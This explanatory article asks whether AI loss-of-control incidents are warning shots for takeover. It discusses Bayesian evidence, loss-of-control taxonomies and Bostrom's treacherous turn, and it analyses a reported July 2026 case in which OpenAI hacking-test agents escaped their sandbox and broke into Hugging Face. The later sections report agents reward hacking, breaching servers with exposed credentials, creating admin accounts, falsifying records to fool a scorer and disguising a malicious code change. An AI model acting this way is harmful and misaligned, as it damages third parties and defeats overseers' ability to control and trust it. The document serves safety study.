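# AI loss-of-control incidents as warning shots: whether they are early evidence of takeover and whether they bring regulation

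## What loss of control, takeover and a warning shot mean

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm and could alert people to a much larger danger. That larger danger is usually an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions against human wishes. The term comes from gunnery, where a gunner misses on purpose to send a signal. The comparison is loose because nobody intends an AI incident as a signal, so it serves as a warning only to people who notice it and learn from it. A near miss is any event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, whether or not anyone notices it.

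In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would raise their scores. The immediate harm was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the incident a "warning shot".

### Two claims in one phrase

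People who call an incident a warning shot usually make two claims. The evidential claim is that the incident raises the probability that AI development is heading toward takeover. The political claim is that it will push governments to act.

How strongly an incident counts as evidence of a coming takeover depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the incident is if a takeover is coming than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose someone puts the chance of an eventual takeover at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a certain kind of escape is twice as probable in a world heading for takeover as in a world that is not. After one such escape, the odds are 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Even a frightening escape leaves the estimate at 10 per cent if it is equally probable in both worlds.

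Whether an incident brings regulation depends on attention and on institutions. In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. An event can do this even if it provides very little information.

So an incident can be evidence about containment without having any public effect, because the public may not hear of it. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot", but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox, a software environment that isolates a program from other systems.

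An incident can also have an effect without providing much new evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. The blogger Scott Alexander, who collected reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, found this hard to understand, because anyone who had read the literature on AI risk should have expected something like it. An event that someone fully expected can hardly change their estimate of the risk. Alexander was still glad that people start paying attention once a problem becomes real.

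A sceptic can reach the same combination from the opposite direction. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a hacking system had done what its designers built it to do and that the company had been sloppy, not that an agent had gone rogue. A legislator who fully agreed with him could still vote for rules on how companies secure their tests.

The two claims affect each other. In a post reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and then "look foolish when more evidence comes out". People who exaggerate an incident may win attention at first but lose credibility within months.

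### Agents, misalignment and reward hacking

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. A chatbot that writes out a recipe is not acting as an agent, but the same model is if somebody gives it a web browser and a payment card and it orders the ingredients. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person relies on it, whereas an agent may have placed the wrong order before anyone checks.

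Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Saying that a system pursues something does not assume that it has an inner life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats goals functionally, as people do when they say that a corporation wants to maximise shareholder value, and extends this usage to AI systems whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

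Misalignment does not require disobedience either. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the entire world into paperclips, killing everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander uses the story to answer those who excused the July agents as only doing what OpenAI had told them to do, since the paperclip AI also did only what it was told. He grants that real misalignment will be more complicated, but an order still leaves unstated most of what the person giving it cares about.

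Reward hacking is getting a good score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. This behaviour results from how companies train agents. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then sets it many tasks and reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, including cheats and lucky accidents as readily as honest solutions. Some of the results are merely odd. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5 per cent of unrelated queries, apparently because training had reinforced calculator use.

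Reward hacking is a narrow form of misalignment in which the system pursues a score. On the mildest reading, the system has no further aim once the test is over and is only a nuisance to its testers. Alexander draws on the scenario *AI 2027* for a darker reading, in which the same training also instils a drive to gain capabilities that make success more likely in general. Such a system would have some reason to seek power whatever its task. An incident that looks like cheating on a test does not by itself show which kind of system produced it.

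### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. It comes in degrees, and published definitions differ on how severe it must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, has a stricter definition, which also requires "no clear path to regaining control".

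Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, show how definitions of loss of control differ using the case of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case fits a literal reading of the European wording, but not a definition that requires there to be no clear way to regain control, because people regained it easily.

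The paper reviewed 130 works to find out what writers on the subject mean. It found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. It then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which produced three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Boundary | Invented example |
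|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | An agent that manages hotel bookings cancels 400 reservations to make its own occupancy forecast come true. Staff switch it off the same afternoon. |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is difficult and may be very costly, but is possible | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | An agent that schedules a country's freight locks out its operators and keeps restarting from hidden copies. Ports stand idle for three weeks while engineers replace the servers. |
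| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe, notably human extinction | Agents that run automated laboratories release a series of engineered pathogens, and nobody survives. |

The lower boundary comes from American emergency planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios fall in the bounded category and four, all of them extinctions, in the strict one. None counts as a deviation, since even the least damaging causes about $30 billion in losses. They conclude that deviation is not really loss of control, and that today's incidents therefore are not either, though they allow that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for the larger kinds. Their taxonomy cannot test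 whether today's incidents are early evidence of larger ones, because it sorts events by the damage they cause and not by what they indicate.

The method doesn't separate persistence from severity. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to price, so they gave each scenario the same figure for both. This matters for warning shots. Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers around the world, costs its victims a few million dollars, and reappears after every attempt to remove it. It would count as a deviation by cost, but it would rank much higher by difficulty of containment, and many people would want to call it a warning shot. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead measures the state of control, with warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

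The lack of a common measure has practical consequences. A year before the break-in, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues fear that vague terms will lead people to raise false alarms over small events and overlook early signs of large ones. Even *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, recommends clearer concepts to guard against both overreaction and inaction.

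### Control as the ability to reach goals

Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature never defines control, and so leaves unclear what people would lose. They say people are in control when they can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. On this view, power over other things is secondary, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

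People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, they can no longer do their work reliably, even though no AI has escaped or replaced a judge. This kind of loss doesn't require anything close to superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think it has been possible for a long time.

Control in this sense also depends on whose goals are in question, and at what level. This allows a more exact description of the July events than "loss of control". OpenAI failed to keep a test isolated and Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out of its systems, while most of humanity went on setting and reaching its goals as before.

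The definition helps catch slow damage that a search for escaped machines would miss. It is less useful for identifying incidents that point toward takeover, because an agent that ruins a company's accounts and an agent that hides from its developers both keep somebody from achieving a goal.

### Takeover and the rogue AI

Takeover requires not only that humans lose control, but also that AI systems gain power over human institutions and keep it. Chin and colleagues summarise the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways takeover could disempower people: AI systems might actively exercise power over them, undermine their power to acquire desirable things, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The third could happen even if everyone remained alive and well fed.

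So takeover differs from strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain for their method, so a takeover without mass death has no clear place among their degrees of loss of control. They also count plain malfunctions among the possible causes of catastrophe, and a malfunction could kill everyone without any AI system holding power.

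Incidents well short of takeover can be further divided into misconduct and escape. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, the economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves during a task from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander puts the July agents in the first group.

Hammond's test has two parts. The first is where the system runs. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever controls the computers that hold them can stop the model. An agent may attack a company on another continent while its weights stay where its developer put them. The second part is the purpose of the system's actions. An agent that dodges a restriction to finish a test avoids control only as far as the test requires, whereas a rogue AI in Hammond's sense works to stay outside human control.

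Others use the word more freely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), a think-tank commentary, describes the July agents as an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", because they entered outside networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It also notes that their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power to the machines as a last resort. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really been "running amok". The disagreement over whether the agents went rogue is therefore partly about what the word means, and both sides can agree that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

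Rogue deployments, in which AI agents run on computers for their own ends without the owner's knowledge or consent, fall between Hammond's two groups. They can happen inside the developer's own data centre, where the agents evade control even though their weights have not left. The developer could still cut the power, but would first have to discover the agents.

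## Theoretical arguments about whether failed attempts would come before a takeover

An AI system that wanted power would do best to look harmless until nobody could stop it, because developers will switch off an agent only if they see a reason to. Theorists have argued for more than a decade about whether real systems would be that patient. Impatient systems should make clumsy attempts early, but a patient one could take over without any failed attempt beforehand, and the incidents people do see would come from other, less dangerous systems.

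### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known account of such patience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Its values need not change in between. Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as it can get, and its developers would retrain it if they found out. While they can still retrain it, the AI will get more computing power by doing good work than by starting a fight it would lose. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Treacherous Turn* places the change at the point where an agent can take what it wants by force and resist being shut down. Before that point, the agent gets more of what it wants by trading and being friendly.

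Ordinary safety testing assumes that a thing behaves the same way in the test as in use, as a bridge does under a test load. That assumption can fail for an AI that can tell a test from a real opportunity, so such an AI may pass every test and still be dangerous. If an AI waiting for such an opportunity is as likely to pass as one that shares its developers' aims, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass is no evidence of which one they have built.

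Bostrom's treacherous turn scenario includes many accidents before the takeover. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace the deaths to errors of judgement, and engineers build smarter systems that have fewer accidents. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a sandbox, finds it cooperative and releases it. The trend was real, but it held because weak systems did harm through incompetence, whereas a strong system with the wrong goal does harm by pursuing that goal effectively. The scenario therefore implies that visible incidents will come from the less dangerous systems and that people will draw the wrong lesson from fixing them.

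In one of Bostrom's variants, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for years it does this by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. No earlier test could have found this plan, because the AI had not yet formed it. In another variant, an AI expects its developers to replace it with a model that has similar goals, so it malfunctions in some reassuring way. The developers shut it down, believe they have learned something, and trust the next model more.

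That last variant is logically possible but of little use for interpreting evidence, because if good behaviour and failure can both be part of a plot, no observation counts against the plot. The plain version rules out a strong and badly aligned AI that reveals its goals before it can win. It also assumes a lot about the AI, which must have goals that reach well beyond its current task, hide them from people who are looking for them, and judge fairly accurately when it could win.

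### The narrow window

In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked other researchers for plausible examples of a warning shot. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defined the term as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk. He later said the event would have to change the minds of more than half of those who were sceptical at the time. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea.

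Kokotajlo doubted that a frightening failed attempt would come before a successful takeover. He argued that an AI has to be fairly capable to do damage that frightens people, and that if it is much more capable than that, its attempt will succeed. Only systems between those two levels can fail in a frightening way, and he thought the range was small. A system in that range would also probably realise that it was not yet capable enough to succeed, and wait. The most likely exception he could find was an AI that has little to gain from waiting, and so makes an attempt even though it expects to fail 99 times in 100. He gave something like this a probability of about 5 per cent.

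This argument can hold even if AI progress is gradual and produces many half-capable systems. An AI's skills at deception, judging its own chances and seizing power could all improve smoothly. If it learns to deceive and to judge its chances before it is able to seize power, its first attempt will come when it can win. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny may gain support gradually without the captain getting any warning, because they have enough sense to keep quiet until they have the numbers.

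Writers in these debates call the opposite outcome a "sordid stumble", in which a badly aligned AI attempts a takeover too soon and fails. They associate it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) examines Bostrom's book. There are several reasons to expect stumbles.

An AI may misjudge its chances of a successful takeover, and if there are many such AIs, the first to move will tend to be the most overconfident. Suppose that an AI needs ten years of hidden preparation to win, and that each AI's estimate of this figure is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two. Among 100 AIs, the one with the lowest estimate will on average move after about five years, and lose. Among three, the first will on average move after a little more than eight. This result depends heavily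 on the estimates being independent. A hundred copies of one model may all make the same estimate, in which case they act as one plotter, which is as likely to move too late as too early. A cautious AI could also add several years as a safety margin.

Waiting is also risky for an AI, because companies replace their models often and it may not exist when the opportunity comes. This should push some systems into attempts with poor odds, unless they expect their successors to share their goals, as the self-sacrificing AI in Bostrom's variant does. Present-day models are also much better at some tasks than others. One that is very good at breaking into computers may be poor at predicting how a government will respond, and may therefore overrate its chances.

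The most influential reply argued that Kokotajlo had set the bar too high. The respondent pointed out that even COVID-19 would probably not convince half of the people who doubt that a pandemic could end civilisation. By a more normal standard, the respondent expected plenty of warnings, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. The respondent reasoned that these systems, like nearly all human wrongdoers, would want something smaller than world conquest and so would not wait until they could take over. The respondent saw perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would all want to take over the world, so that nothing short of a failed takeover would look frightening. Kokotajlo accepted that a series of smaller events was more likely than one large event and might be just as persuasive.

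But the same respondent also described how the warnings could stop as developers find and remove visible failures, one kind at a time, until only the patient ones remain. Suppose that AI systems begin with 96 kinds of careless misconduct and 4 kinds of patient misconduct, and that developers eliminate half of the remaining careless kinds every year. After five years, visible misconduct has fallen by 97 per cent, to 3 kinds, but all 4 patient kinds, which are the most dangerous, remain. A repair that changes a system's goals could remove patient misconduct as well, but one that only teaches the system not to get caught would turn careless kinds into patient ones.

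In a later exchange on the same question, another participant estimated the probability of warnings of different sizes, assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem before AI systems became able to do that much damage. The estimates were 95 per cent for minor deception that did some real harm; 90 per cent for acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs; 60 per cent for major damage that would be huge news; and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world. An opponent in the exchange expected no warnings involving deception, meaning no case of a deployed model doing obvious harm while trying to evade detection.

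Neither side thought a failed takeover was likely to come before a successful one. They disagreed about whether lesser misconduct would happen where people could see it, and whether it would be evidence about takeover. In the July 2026 break-in, the agents did something serious and people found out, which counts against the idea that any AI able to do serious harm will hide until it can win. The break-in does not show that a system with larger aims would be as careless, because these agents were after test scores and had no reason to wait.

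### Smoke without a fire alarm

People can still disagree about what visible misconduct means. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a similar argument about how anyone would know that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work) was close. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did not report the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

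Yudkowsky argues that people may ignore smoke because they fear looking panicky. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm. People could dispute every sign until an AGI was running, so those waiting for a clear signal would wait too long.

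Yudkowsky's example of a disputable sign is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected this to require something like general intelligence. Yudkowsky writes that observers learned a little about progress in AI and rather more about chess, which turned out to be possible without general methods. He thought the Go program AlphaGo's victory was better evidence because its methods were more general, but anyone could still reply that Go had been easier than it looked. If an AI broke out of a sandbox, people could similarly disagree about whether AI systems were becoming dangerous or sandboxes had never been very good.

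The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2021) replied that even fires do not work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In her view, what usually gets a group moving is "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion". One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group gradually converges on worry or calm. Embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. Grace also questions whether it was the groups who were wrong, since a person alone may take fright too quickly. She does not rule out an alarm for AGI, but she thinks people are wrong to suppose that everything depends on one.

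Grace repeats a detail from the original study that supports her opponent's case better than her own. Most of the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, rather than that they had been embarrassed. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a truth gas. When evidence is ambiguous, people can sincerely find an innocent explanation for each new piece, and then the evidence does not accumulate.

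Her account is still the better guide to AI incidents, because many observers have years to compare notes, and disputable evidence can change an estimate without settling it. How people react as a group is a separate question from how much an incident should change one careful person's estimate. The second question is hard to answer, as Yudkowsky pointed out. If we could watch a thousand Earths go through similar events, he wrote, we could count how often a given sign came before AGI, but we have only one Earth and don't yet know its outcome.

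### How much an incident should change an estimate

The thousand Earths still make the arithmetic easier. Suppose that 100 of them are heading for an AI takeover, which corresponds to a prior estimate of 10 per cent. Suppose also that the probability of an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company is 0.9 on an Earth heading for takeover and 0.6 on any other. Then 90 of the first 100 Earths have such an incident, and so do 540 of the other 900. People who know only that their own Earth has had one are on one of these 630 Earths, 90 of which are heading for takeover, so their estimate should rise from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

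If the probability of the incident on the safe Earths is 0.1 instead of 0.6, only 90 of those 900 Earths have it, and the estimate rises to 90 out of 180, or 50 per cent. The incident, the prior and the opinion about how dangerous systems behave are the same in both cases.

| Probability of the incident if no takeover is coming | Estimate after the incident (prior 10 per cent; probability 0.9 if takeover is coming) |
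|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 per cent |
| 0.6 | 14 per cent |
| 0.3 | 25 per cent |
| 0.1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.01 | 91 per cent |

All these figures are invented, but they illustrate the real disagreement. A worried expert and a sceptic can agree that AI systems heading towards takeover would often break out of their tests, but disagree about how often harmless systems would do it too. A system that is only reward hacking will still leave a poorly secured sandbox if the answers are outside. The more common such systems are, and the worse companies are at building sandboxes, the weaker an escape is as evidence of takeover.

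The answer also depends on how detailed the description of the incident is. Many harmless systems would fit the description "an agent broke the rules of a test". Far fewer would also conceal what they did and carry on after the test had ended, when there was no score left to gain. Such details can shift the ratio more than the size of the damage does, so a careful investigation may be more informative than dramatic news coverage.

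The 0.9 is also questionable. Someone who believes firmly in the treacherous turn should expect the systems on takeover-bound Earths to behave well beforehand. If only 0.3 of those Earths have a clumsy escape, against 0.6 of the others, the incident lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 5. That would be an odd conclusion to draw from an escape. But an Earth has many AI systems, and one system's escape can also be evidence about the others. A careless agent that escapes is poor evidence of its own long-term plans, but it may be good evidence that the company's containment does not work and that its training methods produce goals nobody asked for. Both problems would help a patient system built by the same company.

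Small updates can add up, as Grace's account suggests. Starting from 10 per cent, ten independent incidents, each with a ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, would raise the estimate to about 87 per cent. But incidents are seldom independent. If one flaw in a common training method caused all ten, the other nine add little evidence beyond the first.

A sceptic's estimate of the risk can also stay low after a large incident. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics about a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. The post treats this as inertia, but the change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is stronger than the 1.5 in the first example above and would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 22.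 The sceptics' final figure is low mainly because they started low. One can still ask why they think such a disaster would be only about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not.

The same arithmetic applies when nothing happens. Anyone who would be more worried after an incident has to be at least a little less worried without one. If the probability of an escape is 0.9 when systems are dangerous and 0.6 when they are not, a period with no escapes should cut the estimate of danger from 10 per cent to just under 3. Most of that fall depends on assuming that dangerous systems are very likely to reveal themselves. If they are patient, so that the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.6, the same quiet period lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

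A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when developers have been removing the visible failures, because incidents would then become rarer even if AIs that were waiting for a better opportunity remained. The public also sees only the incidents that companies disclose, so a lack of reported escapes may mean only that a company has not announced them.

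## What investigators found about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of it, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning. These records include evidence of what the agents were after, whom they tried to deceive, and whether they stopped once they had what they needed, which could help to tell a dangerous system from a careless one.

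### A hacking test with impossible tasks

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal service.

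Two models took part in the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95 per cent of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

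The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, which would make those tasks impossible. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. On May 12 an agent in training left a note in the internal software service, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. By the end of May, agents were exchanging notes there and had found a way onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed both. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI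 rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The company says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They also worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it, which took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the full report.

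At that point, the agents could have passed by submitting the flag, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. Hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look like honest work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that this effort did not improve their scores.

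The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One with a large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with that agent. The agents also set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes, but these did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

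Some agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Early the next morning it got the company's servers to disclose internal files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By July 13, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. METR saw no sign that they found what they were looking for, a general way to fool the scorer.

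The attack had largely died down before anyone acted against it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How the two companies found out

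On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

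OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in through a different intrusion. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company's network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model in the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, and regained access with material that the earlier agents had left behind. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. They are also separate from the sandbox escape that OpenAI had disclosed on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in that escape a pre-release model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

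While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Agents had first got into Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier.

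In its public admission on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had broken in to get the answers. It gave few other details. Experts who spoke to Booth that week did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together or what their instructions were. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at the end of the month, with contributions from OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to release its own. OpenAI released its report on August 26, the same day as the outside inquiry, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

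### The outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The inquiry's seven questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they collaborated and whether they hid their actions.

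The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. A transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had planned a single visit and at first supplied fewer than 300 transcripts, which it had selected itself. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked random messages from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. They found that the first set covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. When the investigators repeated the check with 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a particular agent.

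About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are fairly reliable for that period. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board.

### What the agents were after

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI models read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

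| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other test runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To get their target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

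Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. This corrects OpenAI's first account, that the models were stealing answers, because many already had the answer and were looking for a way to get it accepted. The correction is modest, since both aims are forms of reward hacking and METR says they were often hard to tell apart. METR also did not check the classifications in detail.

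Reward hacking is a weaker explanation for why agents helped each other at their own expense. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but might teach the others something about the scorer. One hesitated because it had plenty of budget left, then reasoned that the information had "high value to many" and apparently went ahead. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and it thinks this habit carried over.

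The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it counted as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. It found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried.

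Agents also tried to mislead the scorer about what they had done. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

When agents wrote about falsifying their records, their reasoning was only about the automated scorer, not people. They often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans. One of the clearest was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled a harmless diagnostic. The agents do not seem to have expected anyone to read their reasoning, and METR found no attempts to doctor it. The reasoning is therefore better evidence of their aims than a statement meant for an audience would be, though a model's written reasoning may not include everything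 that influences its behaviour.

### Limits of the inquiry

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators also admit they were aware that if they were too harsh, companies might not invite outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

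The investigators had six days to go through 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. That was too much for people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had joined the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Its account of the mislabelled change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. These problems matter most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, which depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol reported from its searches. The count of agents on the board depends much less on its judgement.

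The agreed scope left out how training produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and the events of July 19.

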